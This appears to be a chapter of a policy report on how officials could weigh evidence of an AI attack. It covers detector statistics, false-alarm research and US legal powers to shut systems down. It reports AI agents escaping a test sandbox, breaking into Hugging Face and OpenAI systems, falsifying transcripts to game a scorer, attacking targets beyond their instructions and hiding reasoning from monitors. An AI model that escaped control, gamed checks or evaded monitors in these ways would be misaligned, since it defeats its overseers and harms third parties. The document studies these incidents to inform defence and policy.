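A detector can be right on 999 days in 1,000 and still be wrong almost every time it sounds an alarm, if real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. One alarm may justify a minor precaution, but it is a poor reason to believe that an attack has begun.

### One alarm, then two

Suppose an AI attack begins about once in 100 years and a detector checks for one every day. The detector catches 99 percent of attacks and sounds a false alarm on one in 1,000 days without an attack. A century has about 36,525 days, so on average the detector will give 0.99 true alarms and 36.5 false ones. The chance that an alarm is real is 0.99 divided by 37.5, or about 2.6 percent.

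The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. An alarm is 990 times as probable on a day with an attack as on a day without one (0.99 divided by 0.001). Before the alarm, the odds of an attack that day are 1 to 36,524. Multiplying by 990 brings them to about 1 to 37. An attack remains improbable despite this very strong evidence because it was so improbable to start with.

Suppose we add a second detector that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first one's. Both will sound in 98 percent of attacks (0.99 × 0.99). On a day without an attack, both will sound one time in a million (0.001 × 0.001), or 0.0365 times a century. A double alarm therefore has about a 96 percent chance of being real (0.98/(0.98 + 0.0365)). Requiring both alarms raises the share of missed attacks only from 1 to 2 percent.

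The 96 percent figure assumes that the detectors are fully independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of each detector's false alarms come from a shared cause that sets off both detectors on one day in 10,000. The other false alarms coincide by chance on 0.0009 × 0.0009 of days, or less than one in a million. A century then has about 3.7 false double alarms, a hundred times as many as before, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to 0.98/(0.98 + 3.7), or about 21 percent.

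A third detector with the same shared fault would leave the probability of an attack at 21 percent. A much worse detector of a different kind would help more, provided its false alarms never had the same cause as the others'. Even if it caught only 80 percent of attacks and gave a false alarm every ten days, its alarm would raise the probability to about 68 percent.

The American military applies this reasoning in a rule it calls dual phenomenology. Two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radars, should agree before officers treat a missile warning as confirmed. Sunlight on clouds may cause a false alarm from a satellite, as it probably did in 1983, but it does not appear on radar. A falling piece of an old rocket can cause a false alarm on radar, but it has no hot motor for a satellite to detect. Agreement between two satellites of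 the same design would be weaker evidence, and agreement between two screens fed by one faulty computer would add none.

All these figures also depend on how often attacks happen.

| Average time between attacks | One alarm | Two independent alarms | Two alarms, a tenth of false ones shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 21% | 99.6% | 73% |
| 100 years | 2.6% | 96% | 21% |
| 1,000 years | 0.3% | 73% | 2.6% |

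Even an alarm that is probably false can justify acting. The $20 billion shutdown in the earlier example had a threshold of 0.4 percent, so a single alarm with a 2.6 percent chance of being real would be enough. A country that shut down on every such alarm would do so about once every three years. Over a century, it would spend about $750 billion and avert almost $5 trillion of harm. A one-day worldwide power cut has a threshold of roughly 10 to 20 percent, so a single alarm would not justify it, and two alarms with a shared fault would barely be enough.

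### What each kind of evidence could show

Nobody has an instrument that detects AI attacks in general, so officials would have to combine several partial sources.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Where it may share a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model behaviour in tests | What a model can do and is inclined to do | Whether it is doing it now | With developer logs, if the model misleads both |
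| Developer logs | Which model acted, when, and sometimes why | Anything on machines the developer does not control | With any AI monitor that reads the same logs |
| Network traffic | Which machines are communicating and how much data is moving | Who or what is behind the traffic | With developer logs, if one company records both |
| Physical damage | That something harmful has happened | The cause, and whether more will follow | Rarely, unless people rely on hacked plant sensors |
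| Intelligence | Who may be responsible and what they want | Often, what is happening this hour | With whatever source the agency relied on |

Tests are mainly useful for estimating how often to expect trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran simulated hacking exercises on an OpenAI model before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its instructions more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. When such a model is in wide use, a result like that is a reason for officials to use a lower row of the earlier table, which assumes more frequent attacks, but it doesn't help them judge whether an attack is under way.

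Logs are more direct evidence, but people have to find the relevant entries. AISI built an automated monitor to catch models cheating in its tests, revised it several times to reduce false positives, and checked it against cases staff had found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may still miss some cheating.

The most revealing logs have been those of a model's visible reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. If a model writes down a plan to deceive its operators, they have evidence of intent that a record of its actions may lack. This evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening, and the accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that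 some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra did this with maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. AISI has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide. For officials, incriminating reasoning therefore remains strong evidence of danger, but innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of safety than it was a year ago.

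Several of these sources could fail together. A model that detects signs of a test may behave well and also write harmless reasoning, so the two reassuring results together would be little stronger evidence than one. Government analysts may have no independent evidence, since players in the RAND exercise noted that the US government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about an AI's behaviour. If an intelligence agency, a regulator and a newspaper all rely on one company's account, officials still have only one source. A power company's meter readings or a victim's own records would better confirm a developer's logs, because a fault or an intruder at the developer would probably not affect those records.

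### An adversary that can edit the evidence, and no record of attacks

An AI system, unlike a missile tracked by radar, may be able to alter the record of its own actions, and hiding an attack this way would lower the detection rate. If two independent detectors each caught only half of all attacks, a rule that required both to raise an alarm would catch a quarter. The absence of an alarm would also be less reassuring. It lowers the odds of an attack about a hundredfold when a detector catches 99 percent of attacks, but only by half when it catches 50 percent.

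Faked alarms have the same effect as a shared fault. In the earlier calculation, the shared fault set off both detectors once every 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. A hoaxer who fooled both detectors that often would also cut the probability that a double alarm is real from 96 to 21 percent. The hoaxer could be a rogue AI, a hostile government or a prankster. Officials can limit the damage by keeping at least one source that a remote attacker cannot reach, such as a technician who reads a meter in person.

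The other difference from missile warning is the lack of a record. NORAD held thousands of conferences about minor alarms, so it knew how often its sensors produced them. No AI system has attacked a whole society, but the absence of attacks so far is weak evidence that they are rare. If attacks happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−rn), which falls below 5 percent when rn is more than about 3. Two years with capable AI agents and no attack would therefore rule out only rates above 1.5 a year at 95 percent confidence, which leaves every row of the earlier table compatible with the record.

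Smaller incidents have already occurred. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes one of AISI's own, in which agents in a hacking test took sustained action against real people, and calls it one of several across the sector. These incidents show that AI agents sometimes go beyond their instructions and cause trouble outside the laboratory. They are weak evidence of how often an agent would attempt catastrophic harm, because none clearly began as such an attempt.

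### What people saw at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best documented of these incidents. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The timeline below draws on OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What people made of it |
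| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal OpenAI team sees an agent doing so |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that they need not stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert follows the crash of an internal service | Responders find that agents had taken control of the service, and shut it down |
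| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Leaders of incident response do not grasp that agents have been exchanging messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent | It does not know whose agent, and has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | It asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
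| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI | Staff see no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence | They realise they may be investigating the same incident |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI publicly named its models the next day, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI was thus among the last to understand what its own models had done. The discovery of whose models were responsible came about nine days after the serious break-in began and more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June.

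Hugging Face and OpenAI solved the case by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but could not tell who was behind it, while OpenAI had seen signs of trouble on its own network without knowing there was a victim. On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also seen an OpenAI server's name during its investigation. The two companies had gathered this evidence separately, so a fault in one company's logs could hardly have produced the match.

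Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated as evidence. The changes were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the test's automated scorer rather than people. The investigators could establish this motive because the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. The inquiry would have been much harder if the agents had wanted to deceive investigators or had not revealed their reasoning.

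It took weeks to establish the agents' purpose, even though the companies cooperated. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Officials who must decide within hours should probably not expect to know what an AI system wants.

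### Whether the break-in would have met a threshold

How much evidence should suffice depends on the action. On 27 June the choice was whether to stop one test. An alert about hacking during a hacking test is weak evidence of an escape, because such a test is supposed to produce hacking, but stopping the test would have cost very little. If a pause cost $50,000 and would have averted half the losses from a $20 million break-in (these figures are invented), the threshold for pausing would be a 0.5 percent chance of a break-in. Staff who had just found agents using an internal service in a way nobody intended could hardly have been 99.5 percent sure that nothing worse would follow. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

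A national shutdown, by contrast, should require evidence that an attack is part of an attempt to do catastrophic harm. On 16 July, an official who knew only what Hugging Face had announced could be certain that an AI attack had taken place, but the evidence suggested that it was not part of such an attempt. Forlini (2026) later reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, and that the agents only simulated every destructive command they gave to the company's cloud systems. Nobody had been hurt and no equipment had been damaged.

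The official could not have ruled out something worse, because nobody knew which model was responsible or where it was running. Suppose the official put the chance of a catastrophic attack between 0.1 and 1 percent. In the earlier shutdown example, checking first is better than acting at once at any probability in that range, provided that the delay does little harm. Only a few companies could have run such a capable system, so the government could have checked by asking all of them to search their logs that day.

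The danger continued after Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had removed the intruder. On 19 July, agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research computing. The incident therefore justified shutting down the tests and the models involved well before OpenAI acted. It did not come close to justifying cutting off a region's electricity, which would have harmed many people and might not have stopped the computers in question.

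### How advice changed with the suspected attacker

Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it, but this did little harm because its repairs would have been the same whoever was responsible. A government's response might depend on who the attacker was. Smith and colleagues designed RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise partly to find out what officials would want to know when they faced an unidentified attacker. They ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the players had to agree on advice for the president.

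In the first turn, the players learned of the deadly cyberattack on Los Angeles and of similar attacks around the world, but not who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they received confirmation that AI agents outside anybody's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through the world's digital systems and taking over factories. They did not communicate and had no known motive.

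Players who suspected China saw the attack as an act of war, and their advice ruled out asking China for help against a rogue AI. Those who suspected terrorists wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. Players also wanted to know whether an AI had attacked by accident or on somebody's orders, and which machines they could shut down without shutting down everything. By the second turn, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

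Uncertainty about the attacker also changes the threshold. Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a rogue AI is responsible and an 80 percent chance that people are. A compute shutdown would avert half of the loss from a rogue AI but only 5 percent of the loss from human attackers, who have other means. On average it would avert 14 percent (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5), so the threshold for the $20 billion shutdown would rise from 0.4 to about 1.4 percent. Officials therefore need evidence both that an attack is under way and that it is the kind their action would stop.

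The exercise is a limited guide to evidence because RAND told the players in the second turn that AI agents were responsible, so nobody had to decide how much proof of that was enough. In a real crisis, the confirmation might come from a single agency that was 70 percent sure. The Hugging Face case took about a week to solve, as long as the scenario lasted, even though the owner of the attacking system was eager to help.

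### Matching the standard of proof to the action

Laws usually express the required strength of evidence in words. A "credible risk" is one that real evidence supports, with no particular probability. "More likely than not", the usual standard in American civil cases, means above 50 percent. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard, which American courts require before ending a parent's rights, for example. When C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed federal judges in 1982, they put this standard at about 75 percent on average.

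Each standard implies a view about which mistake is worse. Let a be the harm from acting when one should not, and b the harm from failing to act when one should. Acting is better when pb > (1 − p)a, or equivalently when p > a/(a + b). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. A threshold of 75 percent makes sense only if acting mistakenly is three times as bad as mistakenly failing to act. In the earlier example, a mistaken shutdown costs $20 billion and a mistaken failure to shut down costs $4.98 trillion, which again gives a threshold of 0.4 percent. Requiring proof that an attack was more likely than not would block that shutdown in most cases where it was worthwhile.

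The table below matches each standard to actions whose harms roughly fit it. The last column gives the likelihood ratio the evidence would need to meet that standard, assuming one attack a century and one check a day.

| Standard | Suitable actions | Likelihood ratio needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credible risk | Pausing a test, isolating a data centre, a short compute shutdown | About 150 for a 0.4% threshold |
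| More likely than not | A worldwide power cut lasting about three days | About 36,500 |
| Clear and convincing | Longer worldwide cuts, or acts nobody can undo, such as nuclear explosions in space | About 110,000 |

The three-day cut is in the middle row because the earlier figures for a one-day cut imply a threshold of roughly 28 to 64 percent for it. One good detector has a likelihood ratio of 990, which meets only the lowest standard. Two good detectors that share a tenth of their false alarms reach about 9,700, which still falls short of "more likely than not". Two fully independent detectors reach 980,000, which meets all three standards. For the most damaging actions, independence between detectors therefore matters more than the quality of any one of them.

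There is a reasonable case for requiring stronger evidence than a comparison of the likely harms implies, because frightened officials may overestimate the probability of catastrophe and dishonest ones may invent it. A court can judge whether the evidence shows that something happened, but it can hardly test a claim that the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent rather than 0.3 percent. So a standard as loose as "credible risk" might permit almost anything. However, a high standard of proof may favour attackers who leave little evidence.

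One way to reduce this conflict is to apply different standards of proof to facts and forecasts. A law could require clear and convincing evidence that an AI system was acting outside its operator's control, since logs and victims' records can establish this. Nobody can prove in advance that the system would go on to cause mass harm, so the law could require only a credible risk of it. The law could then permit more severe action when the forecast was stronger. On 20 July 2026, the evidence from OpenAI and Hugging Face would have met the test for loss of control, but the evidence of coming mass harm was weak. Such a law would therefore have allowed the government to stop those models and do little else.

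## How false alarms affect the response to the next warning

Mass sheltering protects only the people who obey the order, so a false alarm could do lasting harm if it makes people ignore the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Roulston and Smith assumed in their model, described earlier, that the effect was real. American tornado warnings are a good test because about three-quarters of them are false alarms and the share varies from place to place.

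### Tornado warnings

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares tornado deaths and injuries since 1986 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that turn out to be false). The analysis allows for each tornado's strength, how often tornadoes struck the area and how much notice people had. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between areas, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. This is the most worrying evidence for a cry-wolf effect because it concerns real casualties. But it doesn't show what people did when they heard the warning, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for some other reason.

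For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 people by phone in 17 places between 2008 and 2010, within a few weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning. Where the county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18 percent lower. They rightly urge caution about this result. Only 11 percent of the households in the sample took part. More importantly, 17 places give only 17 false-alarm ratios to compare, so a few unusual counties could have produced the pattern.

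*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such pattern in four online surveys of about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people there said they had acted on a past tornado alert. Surveys of this size would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one in Trainor's interviews, so the two results conflict. This may be because Lim's respondents could be recalling a tornado from long ago, while Trainor's were describing the previous few weeks.

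### Why measured and perceived rates disagree

People have little idea how often their local warnings are false. Lim and colleagues' respondents guessed 39 percent on average, but the true average for their counties was about 87 percent. The guesses did not correlate with the true figures.

Part of the explanation is that residents and forecasters count different things as false alarms. The National Weather Service records one whenever no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning, and it doesn't tell the public afterwards. Someone who spent the warning in a basement while hail broke the windows may well think the warning was correct. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen as forecast, and 35 percent described a warning issued without good cause.

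The perceived false alarm rate also depends on the person. In Trainor's interviews, people who trusted their local forecasters reported fewer false alarms. In Lim's surveys, people who thought false alarms were common were slightly *more* likely to have taken shelter or other action. People who take warnings seriously may notice when nothing happens. That is a more likely explanation than false alarms encouraging people to shelter, and it would produce this result even if false alarms discouraged everyone a little.

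Measured false-alarm rates avoid that problem, but they compare places rather than people. They can also affect behaviour even if nobody can state them, just as people stop looking up when a neighbour's car alarm keeps going off.

Surveys of what people say they would do next time are also inconclusive. After a false alarm, 44 percent of Lim's respondents said they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. Overall, the tornado evidence suggests that frequent false alarms may have a modest effect on how people respond to warnings, but it gives little reason to think that a single one ruins the response to the next. A false order to shelter from an AI attack could still damage trust more than a false tornado warning, because people might lose several days' wages instead of half an hour in the basement.

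### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Phone data can show what people did without relying on their memories. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, tracked the movements of 17 million mobile devices, minute by minute, around more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly at first when an alert sounded, but by the summer they moved much less.

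The phones' altitude readings showed that fewer people were going underground, and the response fell just as much among people who were away from home and could not shelter in their own hallway. This suggests that the decline was not simply due to people finding better ways to shelter. False alarms did not seem to be the cause either, since the response fell by similar amounts in places with above-average and below-average rates of false alarms. It fell somewhat more where people had recently spent longer under alarm, which Van Dijcke and colleagues interpret as fatigue.

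This comparison can't rule out a cry-wolf effect, because false alarms may have been common enough everywhere to discourage people. It does suggest that people can tire of warnings even when the warnings are justified. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the response to the alerts still prevented 1,269 to 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35 to 45 percent of the number recorded. If people had kept responding as they did at first, 8 to 15 percent of the recorded casualties might also have been avoided.

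People may decide that a warning is false while it is still in force. Black and Ashley (2011) cite research in which tornado warnings reduced casualties most when they came 10 to 15 minutes before the tornado, while much longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning. One suggested reason is that people give up waiting. An AI attack might have no predicted time of arrival, so people might give up on a sheltering order on the first day.

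The cost of lost trust depends on how soon a real attack is likely. Suppose a sheltering order, like the shutdown in the earlier example, costs $20 billion and would avert $5 trillion of harm in a real attack. If a false alarm made the next order 10 percent less effective, it would add $500 billion to the harm from a later attack. With a 1 percent chance of an attack before people forget the false alarm, the expected cost is $5 billion, which raises the threshold for the first order from 0.4 to 0.5 percent. With a 10 percent chance, the threshold rises to about 1.4 percent.

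### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false phone alert to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) describes what went wrong. It was prepared for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters and phone networks.

A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency had decided to run a surprise drill at the 8 a.m. change of shift. The incoming supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing staff, so nobody was overseeing the new shift when the drill began. The first supervisor phoned the officers on duty, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained "This is not a drill", a line from the script for a real attack.

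One officer later wrote that he heard that line but not the word "exercise". He chose the live alert from a menu that also listed the test alerts. The software required confirmation, as it did for tests, and he clicked yes. The other officers in the room knew it was an exercise, but the procedure did not require him to ask them. He refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators could not fully judge his account.

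The alert went out at 8:07. By 8:09 the agency's director had told the governor that it was false. The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped further transmissions but did not notify people who had already received it. The agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20. The governor shared it at 8:24; he could not post earlier because he did not know his Twitter password. Staff had no template for a correction and had to work out which type of message to use. The correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

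Researchers who spoke to residents after Hawaii's false missile alert mostly heard about something calmer than the "widespread panic" that McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, described to a Senate committee on the FCC's behalf. Jennifer Trivedi, an anthropologist sent by the University of Delaware, began interviews two days after the alert and found mainly confusion, followed by frustration. Almost nobody used the word "panic". DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, found that people looked for more information and watched what others were doing, and that some were fatalistic. Looking for confirmation is sensible, but a missile from North Korea would have arrived in only about 20 minutes.

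The day after Hawaii's false missile alert, the FCC's chairman said that false alerts undermine public confidence and make real warnings less effective, according to MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018). In the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, however, DeYoung says that false alarms generally don't lead people to disregard later warnings, although people in her study said they would trust a future tsunami warning more than a future missile warning. The loss of trust may therefore be limited to warnings about the same kind of danger. But Hawaii has had real tsunamis and no missile attacks, so people might have given the same answer before the alert.

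The state agency soon began requiring two officers to approve every alert and test, and wrote a template for corrections. McGinnis said a second approval would have prevented the alert, because only one officer believed the threat was real. Getting that approval need not take long if both officers are in the same room. In its final report, the FCC advised agencies not to say "this is not a drill" during drills, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (2018).

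New federal rules followed in July. The FCC's *Amendment of Part 11 of the Commission's Rules* (2018) required broadcasters and cable companies to report a false alert within 24 hours of discovering they had sent it. It also made realistic public tests easier to arrange, but limited each agency to two a year so that people would not tire of them.

### When officials lose their nerve

The officer who sent Hawaii's false missile alert lost his job, and the head of the state's emergency management agency resigned. The agency suspended its missile drills while it investigated, which prevented another mistake of the same kind but left staff with less practice for a real attack. A false alarm might make officials too afraid to give the next order, or make the public too distrustful to follow it.

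For a grid cut or a compute shutdown, officials' willingness to act matters more than the public's, because neither action requires millions of people to cooperate. If a false alarm and a miss would each end an official's career, the official's personal threshold for acting is 50 percent, even if the threshold for society is 0.4 percent. In practice, a false alarm may do more damage to a career, because one person is blamed for it, while the blame for a miss may be spread among everyone who failed to see the attack coming.

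Governments sometimes punish the opposite error, false reassurance. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassurances given before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. An appeal court later cleared the scientists, but an adviser who remembered the case would have good reason to warn too often.

There is little direct evidence of how officials behave after a false alarm. The closest comes from tornado forecasters, whom the National Weather Service assesses on both false alarms and misses. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters began to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. False alarms fell, but forecasters also missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. One interviewee told the newspaper that the forecasters' skill had not changed.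 Another, Simmons, sees merit in reducing false alarms because a tornado is more likely to kill people in an area with a high false-alarm ratio.

This policy change shows that an agency can reduce false alarms without getting any better at detecting danger. It doesn't show that individual forecasters were afraid. The tradeoff may be worthwhile for tornadoes, since the United States has more than a thousand a year and a better response to most warnings can make up for some extra misses. The same tradeoff would be much worse for an AI attack that might happen only once.

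### Causing false alarms on purpose

An adversary could try to set off false alarms until the public or officials stopped responding, and then attack. The studies of tornado and air-raid warnings did not test this tactic, so the idea that an AI system could use it is an inference. The tactic does have a military precedent. In May 1973, Israel called up reservists at considerable expense because Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, but no attack came. Egypt kept holding exercises near the Suez Canal, and when its army gathered there again in October, Israeli intelligence thought until the last hours that this was probably another exercise. The exercises were part of an Egyptian deception plan, though historians disagree about how much they contributed to the surprise.

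An adversary could use false alarms to stop officials from responding, even if those officials never tire of alarms and never fear for their jobs. If real attacks come once a century and the adversary sets off one convincing false alarm a month, only about one alarm in 1,200 is real. That is 0.08 percent, which is below the 0.4 percent threshold for the $20 billion shutdown, so officials who went by the record would stop responding. If they responded every time, the shutdowns would cost $240 billion a year.

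But officials should not judge a new warning only by the record of past false alarms if they suspect that somebody is causing them. A series of faked alarms, unlike a faulty sensor, is evidence of an enemy who may be preparing something worse. Each faked alarm also gives investigators a chance to discover how the enemy produced it and fix the weakness. An agency that dismisses every false alarm as a glitch misses both the evidence and the chance to fix the weakness, so it should treat an unexplained alarm as a possible intrusion until it finds the cause.

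Authentication can stop some fake alerts. The FCC's 2018 rules require broadcasters' equipment to reject internet-based alerts with invalid digital signatures, though they do not require every alert to be signed. A valid signature shows that an alert came from an authorised sender, so checking signatures would not have stopped the Hawaii alert, and it would not stop an attacker who fed false readings to the officials who send alerts.

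Officials can also make their first response cheap enough to repeat. If they isolated only one data centre after each alarm, at the $50 million assumed earlier, a monthly hoax would cost $600 million a year instead of $240 billion. There is also some encouraging evidence about the public in the Ukrainian study. On days when the government added a nationwide warning based on specific intelligence, people responded about 50 percent more strongly to local alerts than to similar alerts in the same period, even though they had already lived with air-raid alerts for months.

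## Who can order a shutdown under existing law

The owners of an AI system, or of the machines it runs on, could stop it fastest, and they do not need emergency powers to do so. Government powers matter when the owners refuse to act, cannot act or do not know that anything is wrong. Congress has not passed a law for that situation, so officials would have to use laws about grid attacks, war, foreign threats or exports. In June 2026, officials used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models offline.

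### Who could act first

The developer is usually quickest, because it can stop serving a model on its own computers without asking anyone. According to Scribner, OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not wait for a person to act. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account almost as fast, since its contracts usually let it cut off customers who use its computers for hacking. The owner of a shared data centre may take longer, because it rents out space and power and may not know what its tenants' machines are doing.

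A network provider can stop carrying a data centre's traffic, but large data centres buy connections from several companies, and one open connection may be enough for the AI. A utility can cut the power in minutes by opening a breaker, but state-approved rules generally require it to supply its customers, with exceptions for things like unpaid bills and dangerous wiring. A utility that cut the power because it wrongly believed an AI had gone rogue could face a large claim for damages.

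If none of these companies will act, somebody can ask a court to make them. A federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. In 2011, a judge let the Justice Department replace the servers behind Coreflood, a malicious program that had infected about two million computers, and send infected machines a command to stop running it. The lawsuit named only "John Does", so the government did not have to know who was responsible. Unlike Coreflood, a capable AI might react to the lawsuit, and the judge might have to rely on logs that the AI had falsified.

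The federal government comes last in this order because officials have to find a legal power that applies, and sometimes the president has to declare an emergency first. A federal shutdown can still be fast when the company cooperates. Anthropic, for example, took its models offline less than five hours after receiving the government's letter.

### The Brown University ladder

Colgan and colleagues, whose paper Brown University published in October 2026, rank the possible responses from the least to the most drastic.

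| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily and cancel credentials | Developer, cloud company | The AI has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
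| 4. Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compel network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges, data-centre operator | Officials must reach many companies, using legal powers that are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

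The paper considers a power cut most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that somebody can identify. It is not mainly about a threat to civilisation, in which officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Its example is the agent described earlier, which a mid-sized firm adapted for cyber operations. The first three steps fail in turn because of the false logs, the unrecorded credentials and the developer's lack of control.

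Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the right building, backup generators, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. Because no official could cut the power both quickly and lawfully, they call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop" to a court order. They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

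The conclusion is convincing when an operator refuses to cooperate, but many operators would probably switch off a tenant's machines if the FBI called with good evidence. The paper also accepts that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A compulsory grid cut would therefore be both necessary and effective in only a fairly narrow range of cases, though the paper's example may well be one.

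### Four federal powers and where they fall short

The four powers below are the most obvious candidates for issuing an emergency order, a binding government instruction to immediately restrict or stop an AI system.

| Power | Legal condition | Who decides | What it permits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | A cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack is seriously disrupting the grid, or is about to | The president declares a grid security emergency, then the energy secretary gives orders | Measures to protect or restore the grid, for 15 days at a time |
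| Communications Act, section 706 | War or a threat of war for wired networks, or any national emergency for radio | The president | Closing or taking over communications facilities |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | An unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad | The president, after declaring a national emergency | Blocking transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest |
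| Export controls | Varies by rule; one covers technology that a foreign military intelligence service might use | The Commerce Department | Requiring a licence before foreigners receive the technology |

Congress wrote section 215A to keep the grid working. The agent in the Brown scenario has broken into utilities, so the energy secretary could perhaps order its data centre disconnected to protect them. If it had broken only into hospitals, the section would not apply. An order to switch off the data centre's generators would be hard to justify as protecting the grid, since a building that runs on its own generators takes no power from the grid.

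US energy officials can already authorise grid operators to take data centres off the grid to prevent blackouts. During a heatwave in the summer of 2026, the Energy Department let the grid operator Southwest Power Pool switch them to their backup generators, and it had given another operator, PJM, six such authorisations since May, according to Spotlight PA (2026). *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes a similar order in October. These orders suggest that officials and grid operators could disconnect a data centre quickly, but the orders concern electricity shortages and leave the computers running on backup power.

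Section 706 would let the president close wired networks, including the cables that connect data centres, only during a war or a threat of war. A rogue AI with no country behind it is hard to describe as a threat of war. The president could close radio links in any national emergency, but that would cut off people's phones and leave most data centres connected by cable. It is also unclear whether an AI data centre counts as a communications facility.

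If a rogue AI were renting American computers through a foreign company, the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to forbid cloud companies from dealing with that customer. The act would be much less useful against an American firm's agent running in an American building, because the threat would not come from abroad and there might be no foreign property to block.

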